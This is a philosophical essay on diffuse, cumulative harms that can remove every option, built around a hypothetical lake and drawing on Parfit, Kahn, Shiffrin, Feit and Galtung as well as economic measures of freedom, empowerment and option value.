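# Systemic harms that remove all future options without any single attack

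## A harm that no single act inflicts

A diffuse harm, or systemic harm, is one that many acts or processes produce together, although none of them is an attack and none would be enough by itself. City smog is an example. Most diffuse harms leave people worse off but still able to live in some other way. In the extreme case, people lose every option worth having. An option here means something that a person or group could actually do or become if they chose to. Moral philosophers, economists, lawyers and scholars of culture have worked on parts of this problem, usually under different names.

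Two processes, which can occur together, could produce a loss this complete. In resource deprivation, people lose access to what they need to live or act because the supply runs out, others take it, or the price rises beyond their means. In memetic lock-in, ideas or values that spread by imitation and teaching become so fixed in a population that it can no longer revise them.

### The lake

A thousand households live around a lake, and each draws one unit of water a year. Rain and streams put back 800 units a year, so the lake loses 200. It starts 8,000 units above the point at which it becomes permanently salty, and reaches that point in 40 years.

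People in this valley once lived without the lake by dry farming, growing crops on whatever rain the soil held. The work was hard and the harvests were thin. Lake water makes dry farming unnecessary, so households give it up one by one. Parents do not teach a skill that their children seem unlikely to need. Nobody forbids dry farming or argues against it. By the time the lake turns salty, the last person who knew which seed to keep and when to plough has died, and nobody there can imagine or carry out any way of life except living off the lake.

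Nobody in this case can emigrate. That is a stipulation to rule out escape, and real cases usually differ on this point. People whose wells fail can generally go somewhere else, even if the journey is dreadful and the reception is worse.

The households are ruined only if they lose both the lake and the skill of dry farming. If they lost only the lake, they would go back to dry farming and be poorer, and if they lost only the skill, they would carry on as they are. But the losses are connected, because people give up dry farming when water is easy to get, and then can't stop drawing from the lake, partly because they no longer have the skill. For most of the 40 years the remedy is fairly modest, since the level would stop falling if everybody drew a fifth less or if 200 households returned to dry farming. But each year fewer households know how to dry farm, so the second option can disappear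 long before the water turns.

One household acting alone can do very little. If it permanently stops drawing water on the first day, the level falls by 199 units a year instead of 200, and the lake lasts about ten weeks longer.

Three features of this case define the subject. First, no act in it is an attack, in the sense of something a person does to harm others or deprive them of something. Second, the pressure is cumulative, since one household's draw for a year would do no damage if the other 999 were not drawing too. Third, all the options are lost. Losing options permanently is called foreclosure, and it is total when the people who lost them have no option worth having left.

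Taking water is not an attack, even when people know the supply is shrinking. In year 35 everybody can see the old shoreline high above the water. A household that still fills its buckets may be acting wrongly, but it does so to cook supper, not to harm its neighbours.

A small act can still be an attack. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, considers what people may do to defend against those who would otherwise each inflict a perceptible but quite small harm on each of many victims. Such a torturer might add no more to any one victim's pain than a household takes from the lake, but he would still be a torturer because he aims to cause pain.

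### Four other ways to lose a lake

An earthquake could crack the lake bed and let the water out. That would be a natural disaster, and the households would lose the lake through nobody's conduct. (Real disasters are often less pure. A drought may ruin a valley only because its people had already used up the reserve that would have carried them through.)

A prospector could accidentally turn a freshwater lake salty by drilling one badly placed hole into a bed of rock salt. That single act would be enough to cause the harm, and without it the lake would still be fresh.

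A council could give all the water rights to half of the households and leave the other half to farm the dry slopes. The families on the slopes would have a serious grievance, but they could still make a living, however poor, and might get the ruling overturned. An injustice that leaves people fewer options differs from one that leaves them none, if only because people with some options left can still fight back.

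A siege is the hardest case to tell apart from the lake. If an army upstream diverted just enough water for the lake to fall by 200 units a year, a chart of the water level would look identical to the chart for the thousand households. But the army diverts the water so that the people below will run out, which makes the siege a slow attack.

In both cases the harm is slow, and many people each contribute a little to it. A sentry who turns back one cart of grain does not starve a town by himself. But he and the other sentries are carrying out a plan to starve it, and no such plan connects the households filling their buckets.

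In one respect, a harm without an attacker can be worse than an attack. Besiegers can lift a siege, and they usually want something, most often surrender, so they deliberately leave their victims one option. The households around the lake don't have that option because there is nobody to surrender to.

Real cases sometimes combine deliberate and diffuse harm. A rich household might notice the falling water level and pump extra water so that its neighbours will have to sell their land. Its conduct needs to be judged separately from that of people who contributed to the shortage only by drawing water to cook.

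### The tyranny of small decisions

Related ideas go back at least to the nineteenth century, when John Stuart Mill wrote of the despotism of custom. The peace researcher Johan Galtung called injury caused by social arrangements rather than an assailant "structural violence", and the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described harm in terms of setbacks to a person's interests. Economists and ecologists modeled how users exhaust a shared resource.

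The main starting point for moral philosophers is Derek Parfit's *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit (1984) held that people go wrong when they ignore the effects of what they do together. Shrader-Frechette (1987) connected the chapter with the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which killed or sickened some people and had effects on many others that were supposedly too slight to notice. She agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore acts with such effects on large numbers, but she found his three main arguments for this highly questionable. In a rough draft from 1988, *What We Together Do*, Parfit himself wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to joint effects, as distinct from the effects of each person's act.

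The closest precursor to the lake example comes from economics. Alfred Kahn taught at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, from 1947, according to Joskow and Noll, in *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917‐2010*. *The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966) became well known for its example of Ithaca's railway.

In the 1950s, a passenger railway line served Ithaca. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) describes it as the only reliable way to reach the town in every season, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line did not earn enough, and the railway closed it in May 1959. The closure dismayed travellers, presumably including many who had been driving.

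Kahn traced the outcome to a difference in the size of the choices. A traveller decided about one trip at a time, while the railway had to decide about the whole line for years ahead, guided only by the sum of those trips. It could count the tickets people bought in June, but not what they would have paid to be sure of a train in a January snowstorm, because no one ever sold them that. Kahn wrote that a consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his ...". He put the general point as arithmetic. If a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a large decision X, equal to 100x, it does not follow that those hundred people would have voted for X if asked.

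The economics website Living Economics emphasizes, in a summary of Kahn's article, that small choices also change the choices that come after them. As passengers left for cars and planes, railways found it harder to attract capital and competent managers, service deteriorated, and driving became the more rational choice for those who had stayed. Travellers chose sensibly at each step, but from a shrinking set of options. People will keep driving even as congestion worsens, as long as the trains get worse faster than the roads do.

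Dry farming in the valley disappears in the same way. Each household that gives it up leaves the others with fewer neighbours to swap seed with and learn from, which gives them more reason to give it up too.

Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied Kahn's idea to ecology. By his account, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of conversions of small tracts, without anyone addressing whether so much of it should be converted. The Florida Everglades suffered from "a multitude of small pin pricks": one more drainage canal, road, retirement village, or well for Miami. Nobody chose to reduce the flow of water into the national park or to make its droughts and fires worse, and Odum could not see how anyone would now reverse the "decision" to degrade it. He blamed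 the absence of decisions at higher levels of government, which are supposed to set limits on people's small decisions but had left these matters to the lower levels by default.

These examples prove less than people who retell them sometimes suggest. Kahn claims only that the hundred consumers would not *necessarily* have voted for the outcome. Odum goes further, saying that a majority in Ithaca would have preferred to keep the train and that the public would probably have wanted to keep the marshes, but his article offers no survey for either claim. Someone who is sorry to lose a train may still have been unwilling to pay what it cost to run. Even so, Kahn's weaker claim is enough to show that people freely making each choice is no evidence that they wanted, or would have accepted, the combined result.

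Ithaca differs greatly from the lake because its people kept their cars, buses and airport. Cumulative pressure, without any attack, took away only one of their several options. New Englanders who lost their marshes are in much the same position. The documented cases support the idea that small acts can add up to a large loss nobody chose, but they do not show such a loss becoming total. In the lake case, the loss is total partly because of the stipulation about emigration.

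### Contributors, baselines and two kinds of responsibility

A contributor to a diffuse harm is anyone whose conduct is part of what produces it, whether or not the harm would have happened without them. All thousand households are contributors by this definition. A definition that counted only those whose conduct made the difference might exclude them all, since the lake would have turned salt without any one household's contribution.

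Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more causes than it needed, so that removing any one changes nothing. In Parfit's example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. The lake fits this definition less closely, because no household could ruin it alone within a lifetime, and each one brings the ruin forward by ten weeks. Saying "it would have happened anyway" can also leave out how much later it would have happened. If 199 households stopped drawing, the lake would still lose one unit a year and turn salt, but only after 8,000 years.

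The salt point is a threshold, a level of total pressure beyond which the outcome changes abruptly or permanently. Every unit that people leave in the lake delays that point, but once the lake reaches it, restraint no longer helps. Not every diffuse harm has a threshold, and when one does, the contributors may not know where it is.

Whether the households were harmed, and how badly, depends on the baseline, meaning the situation with which theirs is compared. A household in year 41 has lost nearly everything compared with its own position in year 1, but only ten weeks of fresh water compared with how it would have fared if one particular neighbour had never touched the lake. A child born in year 41 never had the lake or the skill, and so is no worse off than before.

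"Responsible" also has two senses that are easy to confuse. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame, or to a demand for compensation, for what has happened. Forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to help change what causes a harm, whether or not one is to blame for it. For example, a daughter might inherit her parents' household in year 20, when the lake is 4,000 units down and she has not yet drawn any water on her own account. It would be odd to blame her for the missing water, but much less odd to expect her to help cut the yearly draw to 800 and to learn dry farming from whoever still remembers it.

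By year 41 the valley has no fresh water and no one who can farm without it. Is that a harm if nobody did it to anyone? Could a loss like this be total outside an invented valley with no road out? And who is responsible if each of the thousand households can say that it shortened the lake's life by only ten weeks?

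## What makes it harm when nobody attacks

A storm can harm a sailor without attacking him. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, treats this as the same notion of harm that applies when one person injures another, since people have similar reasons to prevent or relieve the injury in both cases. By that standard, the households around the salt lake could have suffered harm even if nobody inflicted it.

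Human conduct can raise the same issue. Campbell (2026) notes in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* that if a passer-by lets a child drown when he could easily have saved her, she suffers the harm of death, but some people would deny that he harmed her. Shiffrin cites the legal scholar Scott Hershovitz, who argued in 2006 that harms are necessarily the products of wrongs. On his view, the result of 40 years of filling buckets is a harm only if a wrong committed during those years produced it.

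Joel Feinberg distinguished harm from wrongdoing. A person has an interest in something, such as health or a livelihood, when they stand to gain or lose by how it goes. Harm in the broad sense is a setback to such an interest, while a wrong violates someone's rights. A storm can destroy a livelihood without wronging anyone. A trespasser who crosses a field and leaves no trace may wrong the owner without setting back any interest much. Feinberg wanted the criminal law to deal with setbacks that are also wrongs, but that concerns when the state may punish people. The ruin of the valley is plainly a setback, whether or not it is also a wrong. It is harder to say what the households were set back from, and which events set them back.

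### Better off without it

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition.

A household's draw for a single year makes the salt arrive less than two days sooner, and its draws over all 40 years make it arrive ten weeks sooner. The counterfactual account counts that as a harm to each of the household's neighbours, but it is a tiny part of what they lost.

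If the other 999 households had drawn nothing, the lake would have taken in 800 units a year and lost one, so the remaining household would never have run short. Together, the 999 households ruin the remaining one, though none of them alone shortens its supply by more than ten weeks.

The usual form of the counterfactual account covers only single events. Anyone who wants to say that the 999 households do a large harm together has to extend it, which is surprisingly hard to get right.

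### Two shots and a blackbird

Philosophers have mostly studied how far the concept of harm extends by using overdetermined cases, such as Parfit's two gunmen, who shoot the same victim when either shot alone would kill him. The counterfactual account holds that an act harms someone only if he would have been better off without it. It therefore implies that neither shot harms the victim, because the other would have killed him anyway.

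The philosopher Neil Feit defends the counterfactual account but adds that several events can together harm someone even if none does so alone. He calls such events a plurality, meaning just the events themselves, taken together. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg compare this in *Plural harm* (2023) to pearls that form a circle although no single pearl does.

There has to be a rule for which events belong to a harmful plurality. A rule that requires only that the victim would have been better off had none of the events happened also admits irrelevant events. If a blackbird was singing nearby, the two shots and the song together meet this condition, because the victim would be alive if none of the three had happened. The obvious repair is to accept only minimal sets, meaning sets that no longer meet the condition if any events are removed. This excludes the song, because the absence of the two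 shots would have been enough to make the victim better off.

This works for the gunmen but fails for the lake. Any one household's drawing passes the test alone, because without it the neighbours would have had ten more weeks, so no larger set can be minimal. Each of the 999 households therefore does a ten-week harm, but together they do none. Carlson and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a case about poison. Two people inject a man with different substances, each harmless without the other, and the mixture kills him. He would have lived if either had held back, so each injection counts as a harm, but the pair of injections does not. This is the wrong result for an account meant to explain harming together.

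Feit has a version of his principle that takes the size of the harm into account, and it does better here. Any 200 of the 999 other households form a smallest set whose draws deprive a neighbour of the lake for good, because without those draws the lake would hold its level. For a neighbour who will live only another 80 years, any 100 are enough, since without their draws the lake would last 80 years. No set of 200 is more responsible than another, and every household belongs to a vast number of them. Feit also lets pluralities that do equal harm combine into a larger one that does the same harm, so all 999 households together ruin the neighbour, which is probably what most people would want to say.

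Carlson and colleagues think Feit's account fails because of the combining step. In their counterexample, a man takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. The pills cure it but give him heartburn, and either alone would have cured it without the heartburn. Each pill harms him, since he would have been better off without it. If each harms him to the same degree, Feit's rule implies that the two pills together harm him. But he would still have the headache if he had taken neither, so the two pills together also benefit him, and the same events can't leave someone both worse off and better off overall.

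The lake case is similar if a household counts its own draws along with everyone else's. If nobody had ever drawn water, everyone would have spent those 40 years on thin harvests. The draws of 800 households do good and no damage, but adding the draws of another 200 ruins the valley. A man who died in year 39 was better off overall because people drew water. Whether a woman who lived through 40 good years and then died of thirst in year 41 was worse off overall depends on how long she would otherwise have lived and how hard dry farming was.

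Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, objects to plural harm at an earlier point. His example is a journal that rejects a paper if either of two reviewers votes against it, and both do. Each would have voted the same way whatever the other did. Petersson argues that if the two votes had not both occurred, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. So the two votes together make no more difference than either does alone. Defenders of plural harm compare the real case with one in which *neither* vote occurs, but nothing in the example makes that the relevant alternative. Petersson concludes that the two gunmen harm nobody, even together. He thinks that, for reasons other than harm, their acts can still be wrong and they can share responsibility for the death.

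In the lake case, his reasoning would reduce the joint harm to ten weeks, because the nearest alternative to a thousand households drawing is 999 households drawing. But his argument depends on the acts being independent, and in the valley they aren't. Households gave up dry farming partly because their neighbours had. If one had kept it up, others might have too, and the difference could have been much more than ten weeks. Petersson allows that people together can make a real difference when they depend on one another, as with two accomplices, neither of whom would have acted alone.

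In his 1988 draft, Parfit also accepted that neither gunman harms him in the sense that matters morally. When neither gunman knows about the other, Parfit could say their conduct is wrong because both intended to kill. That explanation does not apply to the valley, where nobody intended anything like that.

Carlson and colleagues think that to harm someone is to affect their well-being negatively, and that no comparison with what would otherwise have happened can fully capture this. In one case they discuss, a hot-tempered man chokes a philosopher, whom he would have dismembered if he hadn't taken anger management classes. The choking leaves the philosopher better off than he would have been without it, but it obviously harms him.

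They also describe a gunman who shoots a man already killed by someone else's bullet, and whose shot would otherwise have killed him. The plural accounts they examine include both shots in the harmful set, though the late one had no part in the death. Their own idea, "affecting negatively", fits the lake fairly well, because every bucket took water that is now missing and the blackbird took little or none. But "affecting negatively" is close to what an account of harm was supposed to explain, so the idea is a starting point rather than a complete test.

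### When a bad condition is enough

Shiffrin thinks the comparison itself is a mistake. On a non-comparative account, being in a sufficiently bad condition is enough for harm, whatever would have happened otherwise. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a patient's life leaves the patient better off than the alternative, and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that this is harming. Shiffrin still counts the loss of the leg as a harm. The patient needs pain relief and a prosthetic, and the surgeon needed a good justification for causing the loss. She treats overdetermination the same way, holding that killing an innocent person is harmful and wrong even if somebody else would have killed them a moment later.

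Elizabeth Harman's version is more concrete. According to Shiffrin, Harman counts states such as disease, pain and early death as harmful because they are worse in some respect than life in a healthy body. The households in year 41 are thirsty and hungry, so they suffer harm, and we can tell this without working out what would have happened with 999 households or 800.

Shiffrin objects that many harms have nothing to do with health. Suppose a spring in the hills kept the ruined households healthy but left them with nothing to do except queue for their ration. They would not count as harmed under Harman's test. In a 1999 article, Shiffrin suggested that harm involves a serious conflict between a person's will and their experience or circumstances. That would cover the people in the queue, at least while they still wanted something else. It less clearly covers people whom memetic lock-in has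 left content, because they have no thwarted wish. Someone who still thinks these people are harmed probably has a different idea of harm, perhaps that losing options is itself a harm.

The non-comparative account has trouble with losses that leave people comfortable. Ithaca's travellers lost their train, but they still had cars, and a missing train does not put anyone in a bad condition. Losing some of his money doesn't put a billionaire in a bad condition either. Shiffrin would count that as a point in her favour, since she thinks comparative accounts treat too many losses as harms. One could try to combine the approaches by counting a loss as harm only if it takes someone below a minimum level of well-being. Shiffrin replies that a billionaire's broken leg would then be no harm if he stayed above the minimum.

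This reflects a disagreement about how important harm is. Shiffrin argues that people generally have stronger reasons to avoid, prevent and relieve harm than to provide comparable benefits, and that a good account of harm should explain why. Feit gives harm less weight. According to the summary of his book *Bad Things* in the University at Buffalo's *Oxford University Press to publish book by Neil Feit*, he argues that reasons against harming others are relatively weak by themselves, and become strong only when those others have a legitimate interest in one's conduct. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) disputes an earlier version of this defence. If Feit is right, the fact that one household harmed its neighbours by ten weeks matters little unless the neighbours had a legitimate interest in how much it drew. People who share their only lake surely do have such an interest.

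### Violence without an assailant

Johan Galtung went further than any of these philosophers and called such losses violence. In 1969 he defined violence as the cause of an avoidable difference between what people could be, physically and mentally, and what they are. He would not count a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century, which was probably unavoidable, but he would count one today if existing medicine could have prevented it. He called the violence structural when no particular person causes the difference.

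Whether the gap counts as avoidable depends on when it is judged. For most of the lake's 40 years people could have avoided it, but in year 41 nobody in the valley can close it. If avoidability were judged only then, the ruin would no longer count as violence, because it had become permanent. The sensible reading requires the gap to have been avoidable while people could still act.

Galtung also linked structural violence to unequal power and unequal chances in life. The council that gives all the water to half the households fits this much better than the lake, where everybody draws the same amount and is ruined.

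The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that this stretches "violence" too far. The word ordinarily means something like the forceful infliction of injury, which people have particular reasons to fear and restrain. Using it for unjust or wasteful arrangements too can lead people to look for a single cure when the problems need different ones, such as police to stop an assault and a quota to save the lake.

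Coady's objection to the word "violence" seems right, and we lose little by accepting it, because the claim that the households suffered harm doesn't depend on the doubtful claim that they suffered violence. Elizabeth Kahn (2023) does without the word in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*. She defines essentially aggregative harms as those that result from a mass of actions nobody intentionally coordinates, and she treats them as foreseeable social problems. The part of Galtung's account worth keeping is the idea of an avoidable gap, which is a choice of baseline.

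### Worse off than what

The simplest baseline is the households' own past, but the size of the loss depends on which year we choose. The loss is nearly total compared with year 1. By year 40 the skill had already gone, so compared with that year a household has lost only the last of a supply that was about to fail.

A past baseline also misses the harm of blocking a rescue. Shiffrin imagines that Harry is about to save someone and another person keeps stopping him. The victim is no worse off than before, because he was already in trouble. Likewise, a household that wrecks a plan to cut the draw in year 30 leaves its neighbours no worse off than they were that morning. Shiffrin points out that counting the lost prospect of rescue as a way of being worse off brings back the counterfactual comparison.

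Another baseline is a world without the others, but the size of the harm then depends on how many of them are left out, which the baseline doesn't specify. It can also seem unfair, since nobody is entitled to a valley to themselves.

A fair share looks like a more reasonable baseline. The streams put back 800 units a year, or 0.8 for each of the thousand households. Each household draws one unit a year, which is 0.2 too many, or eight too many over 40 years. Together the households overdraw 8,000 units, the lake's entire reserve. By this baseline they do each other an enormous harm, because the lake would have stayed fresh if everyone had kept to their share. The baseline also makes each household's part in the harm smaller. If only one had kept to its share, the lake would have lasted about two weeks longer rather than ten.

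But someone has to decide that equal shares are fair. Perhaps a household with six children should get more than a man living alone. Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* describes Joseph Raz's view that judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about rights and duties. If Raz is right, nobody can use the harm to prove that a household took more than it was entitled to, because they had to decide what it was entitled to before they could measure the harm.

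The choice of default is often less contentious in medicine. Richens and colleagues measure harm against a chosen default action, and suggest a placebo for judging a drug and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent decision. Those defaults exist because doctors have settled on them. The valley's only agreed practice of that sort is drawing one unit a year, and if that were the default, no household would have harmed anybody.

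Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, takes a more general version of this approach. He argues that the counterfactual account runs into trouble because it evaluates every act by the same criterion. In his view, situations raise questions about what is good for people, and only some alternatives bear directly on those questions. This seems the most promising way to work with several baselines. A household deciding whether to fill one more bucket and a council deciding whether to impose a quota have different alternatives, so they can reasonably get different figures. But this approach won't settle disputes about which alternatives were relevant.

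### People born after the loss

A child born in year 41 has no better past to compare with. Comparing her life with what would have happened otherwise doesn't show that she was harmed either, because she would probably never have existed if the valley had limited its draw from the start. People would have lived and worked differently, and met and married different people. Even couples who married anyway would mostly have conceived at other times and had other children. Unless her life is worse than no life, the process that ruined the valley was not worse for her.

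Parfit called this the non-identity problem. In a talk on the subject, he described a community that chooses a cheap energy policy over a more expensive one. The cheap policy greatly increases global warming, which lowers the quality of life for centuries and kills many people. None of the people affected would have existed under the expensive policy, so the cheap one is not worse for any of them, even those it kills. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the choice was therefore no worse. On what he called the No-Difference view, such effects are just as bad as they would be if the same people had existed either way.

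Campbell distinguishes comparative harm from existential harm. A person suffers comparative harm if they would exist under either of two options and are worse off under the one chosen. They suffer existential harm if their life is bad in absolute terms and they would not otherwise have existed. If children in the salt valley live briefly and in agony, they suffer existential harm, and no other baseline is needed. If their lives are hard and narrow but still just worth living, they suffer neither kind of harm. Nor does a contented child born into a society whose ideas nobody can revise any more. Campbell notes that some theories recognise a further consideration, the "non-identity shortfall", when one person's good life is less good than the life a different person would have had.

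Parfit's answer in the talk is similar. He proposes that an outcome can be worse because it is *less good for* people, even if it is not *worse for* any of them. With a fresh lake, different children would have been born, and they would have benefited more from their lives than the children of the salt valley do from theirs.

He also argues against counting only people who exist in both outcomes. Suppose that in the first outcome Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80, in the second Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60, and in the third Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80. If we count only people who exist in both outcomes being compared, the first is worse than the second because Tom dies younger, the second is worse than the third because Harry does, and the third is worse than the first because Dick does. Each outcome is then worse than the next, in a circle, although all three are clearly equally good.

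The argument is strong, but it supports only the conclusion that one outcome is worse than another. It gives no particular child grounds to complain that the households made her worse off. Parfit would say that this makes no moral difference, but many writers on the problem disagree.

On non-comparative accounts, the child herself is harmed, because thirst is a bad condition whoever else might have been born. But defenders of these accounts must accept that her thirst would be the same harm if the valley had been salt since the last ice age, so the loss of the lake matters only as the cause of her thirst. Defenders of plural harm can count the loss of the lake itself as a harm, but they must attribute it to sets of households that nobody formed, and belonging to such a set shows very little about any one household. Defenders of the plain counterfactual account must accept that, if the households'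 choices really were independent, no household harmed any neighbour by more than the loss of ten weeks of water.

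## Losing options, and losing all of them

The households around the salt lake went thirsty, and they also lost two ways of living. Perhaps that loss was a harm in its own right, but to judge this we need some idea of how much they lost, which depends on how we count options. In year 1 a household could live off the lake or farm without irrigation, which makes two options. If we also count smaller choices, such as whether to fill its buckets at the north or south shore or whether to sow barley or rye, it had dozens.

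### Trains and cars

Economists call the alternatives open to a person, who can take one of them, an opportunity set. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) wanted to rank these sets by how much freedom they offer. They started from three axioms, which van Hees explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004). First, all sets with a single member offer the same freedom, because none of them gives the person a choice. Second, a set of two offers more freedom than either of its members alone. Third, adding the same new alternative to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

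Together, these harmless-looking axioms allow only one ranking of sets, by the number of options in each. Suppose you can get to town by train, boat, bus or bicycle. Having only the train offers as much freedom as having only the boat, since neither gives you a choice. Adding the bus to both keeps them equal, so train and bus equal boat and bus. Having only the bus likewise equals having only the bicycle, and adding the boat to both makes bus and boat equal bicycle and boat. The train and the bus therefore offer as much freedom as the bicycle and the boat, whatever these vehicles are like. Similar steps show that larger sets of the same size are also equal, and that a set with more members always ranks higher.

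Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle naive and gave an example against it. Under the principle, having only a train offers as much freedom as having only a blue car. If a red car is added to each option, the train and red car still offer no more freedom than the two cars, even though the person with two cars can only drive. Pattanaik and Xu blamed the axiom that adding the same alternative to both sets doesn't change how they rank, since a red car adds a lot to a train and very little to a blue car.

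The natural fix is to account for how different the options are, but this is difficult. One proposal measures freedom by the distance between the two most different options. Van Hees objects that people allowed to express only far-left and far-right opinions would then have as much freedom of speech as people who could also express everything in between. Pattanaik and Xu later suggested grouping similar options and counting the groups. By that method, a choice between a blue train and a red bus offers as much freedom as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine, because each pair counts as two groups.

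Van Hees tried a rule under which a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already in the set. If one traveller can go to Greece for exactly one week and another for exactly four, they are equally free, since neither has a choice. If we then offer both a three-week trip, the first traveller moves ahead, because three weeks is further from one than from four. If we next offer both a two-week trip, the first traveller stays ahead, because it is one week from the nearest trip in either set. The first traveller can now choose one, two or three weeks, and the second can choose two, three or four. But if we offer the two-week trip before the three-week one, the second traveller ends up ahead, even though both have the same trips as before. Van Hees found similar contradictions with other ways of measuring distance, although he points to theories of diversity that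 avoid them by starting from different assumptions.

Counting options also fails to measure the loss in the valley. After the last dry farmer dies, a household has one way to live, which is to rely on the lake. After the lake turns salty, the household can only go thirsty. It has one option in both cases, so by this count nobody loses any freedom when the valley is ruined. If going thirsty was always an option, the number of options falls from three to two to one, but then the loss that ruined everyone is no bigger than the loss of dry farming, which they hardly noticed.

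### What the options are worth

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought it was a mistake to ignore what the options are worth when measuring freedom. He held that a person's freedom depends on being able to live in ways they have reason to value. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, quotes one of Sen's examples, in which a buyer is offered a second car much like the first but with a defective gearbox. She could reasonably say that the second car adds nothing to her opportunities. The loss of fresh water, by contrast, is enormous even if it removes only one option.

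But people's preferences are an awkward measure of an option's worth, because people often stop wanting what they can't have. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If his freedom depends on whether he can get what he now likes best, he is as free as he was before the ban. Memetic lock-in could make a whole population forget every other way of living and want only the one they have, and by this measure they would have lost nothing.

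Some economists have therefore replaced people's actual preferences with those that a reasonable person might have. Under this approach Bob has a grievance again, but there is little agreement about what counts as reasonable. Costella thinks actual preferences are enough if we ask a different question about them. People express what they care about partly by turning things down, so an option can matter to someone who would not take it. Bob can no longer choose farming *over* medicine, and once nobody in the valley knows how to farm dry, nobody there can choose the lake over dry farming.

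The political philosopher Ian Carter took the opposite view. He defended a measure of overall freedom, how much a person is free to do in total, that doesn't rank actions by their value, and he denied that variety makes a separate contribution. Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, argues that a person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and can gain one without gaining the other. This distinction helps with the odd result about the valley. A household that can live only off the lake has no choice of livelihood, but it is free to draw fresh water, and it loses that freedom in year 41.

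Carter's measure is useful because people who disagree about what makes a good life could still agree on how much freedom someone has lost. But they can't use it to judge whether the remaining freedom is enough. That requires something like Sen's judgement of worth, despite the trouble with Bob.

### Eight rooms

Researchers who study artificial agents and animal behaviour have a measure of options, called empowerment, that doesn't depend on preferences. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared.

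Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it later senses. It is the maximum of I(A; S) over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, where A is the actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is the information, in bits, that one carries about the other. In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, empowerment equals log2 N, where N is the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Someone in a corridor who can walk into any of eight rooms has log2 8, or 3 bits, of empowerment, while someone locked in one room has log2 1, or 0 bits.

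One of the original examples was a maze of squares. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions or stay put, so in five steps it has 3,125 possible sequences of moves. Many of these end on the same square, so with no walls nearby the agent can reach only 61 squares, which is 5.9 bits. Near walls it can reach fewer.

Empowerment counts distinguishable results, so it handles the two cars rather well, but someone still has to decide which differences matter. If both cars go to the same places and we care only about where the driver ends up, the second car adds nothing. It does add something if we also care about the colour of the car he arrives in.

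Empowerment also distinguishes being able to choose an outcome from there being many possible outcomes. If a trapdoor drops a man into one of the eight rooms at random, whatever he does, he could end up in any of them, but his empowerment is zero.

The answer depends heavily on how far ahead we look. On a morning in year 39, a household can do nearly everything it could do in any other year since dry farming disappeared, so its empowerment over a single day has barely changed. But its empowerment over five years has collapsed, because nothing the household does will get it fresh water in year 44.

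It also matters whose actions we are measuring. One household can barely delay the ruin, but all thousand together can prevent it if they act in time. We can't work out what the valley can do by adding up what each household could do alone. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the related point that the single-agent definition of empowerment does not extend directly to several agents that affect one another.

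Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death. This is reasonable for a robot or a bacterium, but a person can lose everything that matters to them long before their empowerment reaches zero. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that empowerment measures possibility, not actual reward. An agent that can choose among eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment whether the rooms are empty or full of food.

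### The wetland

None of these measures, taken at a single moment, distinguishes an option that is temporarily unavailable from one that is permanently lost. A simple economic argument shows why this difference matters. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in 1974, and Claude Henry independently published a version the same year.

Suppose a council can either drain a wetland and farm it, earning 10 in each of two periods, or keep it and earn nothing in the first period. In the second period, the wetland will turn out to be worth either 40 or 0, with equal chances, perhaps depending on whether the town downstream needs it to stop floods. The council can still drain it then and earn 10, but nobody can restore a drained wetland.

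Draining the wetland now is worth 10 + 10 = 20. If the council will learn nothing new before it has to decide again, keeping it is also worth 20 (half of 40), so the two plans are worth the same.

Now suppose the council finds out in time what the wetland is worth. It keeps the wetland if the value is 40, and drains it and collects 10 if the value is 0. Keeping the wetland for now is therefore worth (40 + 10) ÷ 2 = 25. Economists call the extra 5 quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

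A council that ignores the prospect of news will sometimes make the wrong decision. Suppose draining pays 12 in each period instead of 10. The council would compare 24 for draining with 20 for keeping the wetland, and would drain it. But if news is coming, keeping the wetland is worth (40 + 12) ÷ 2 = 26, so the council should wait. With these figures, ignoring the news leads to the wrong choice whenever draining pays between 10 and about 13.3 a period.

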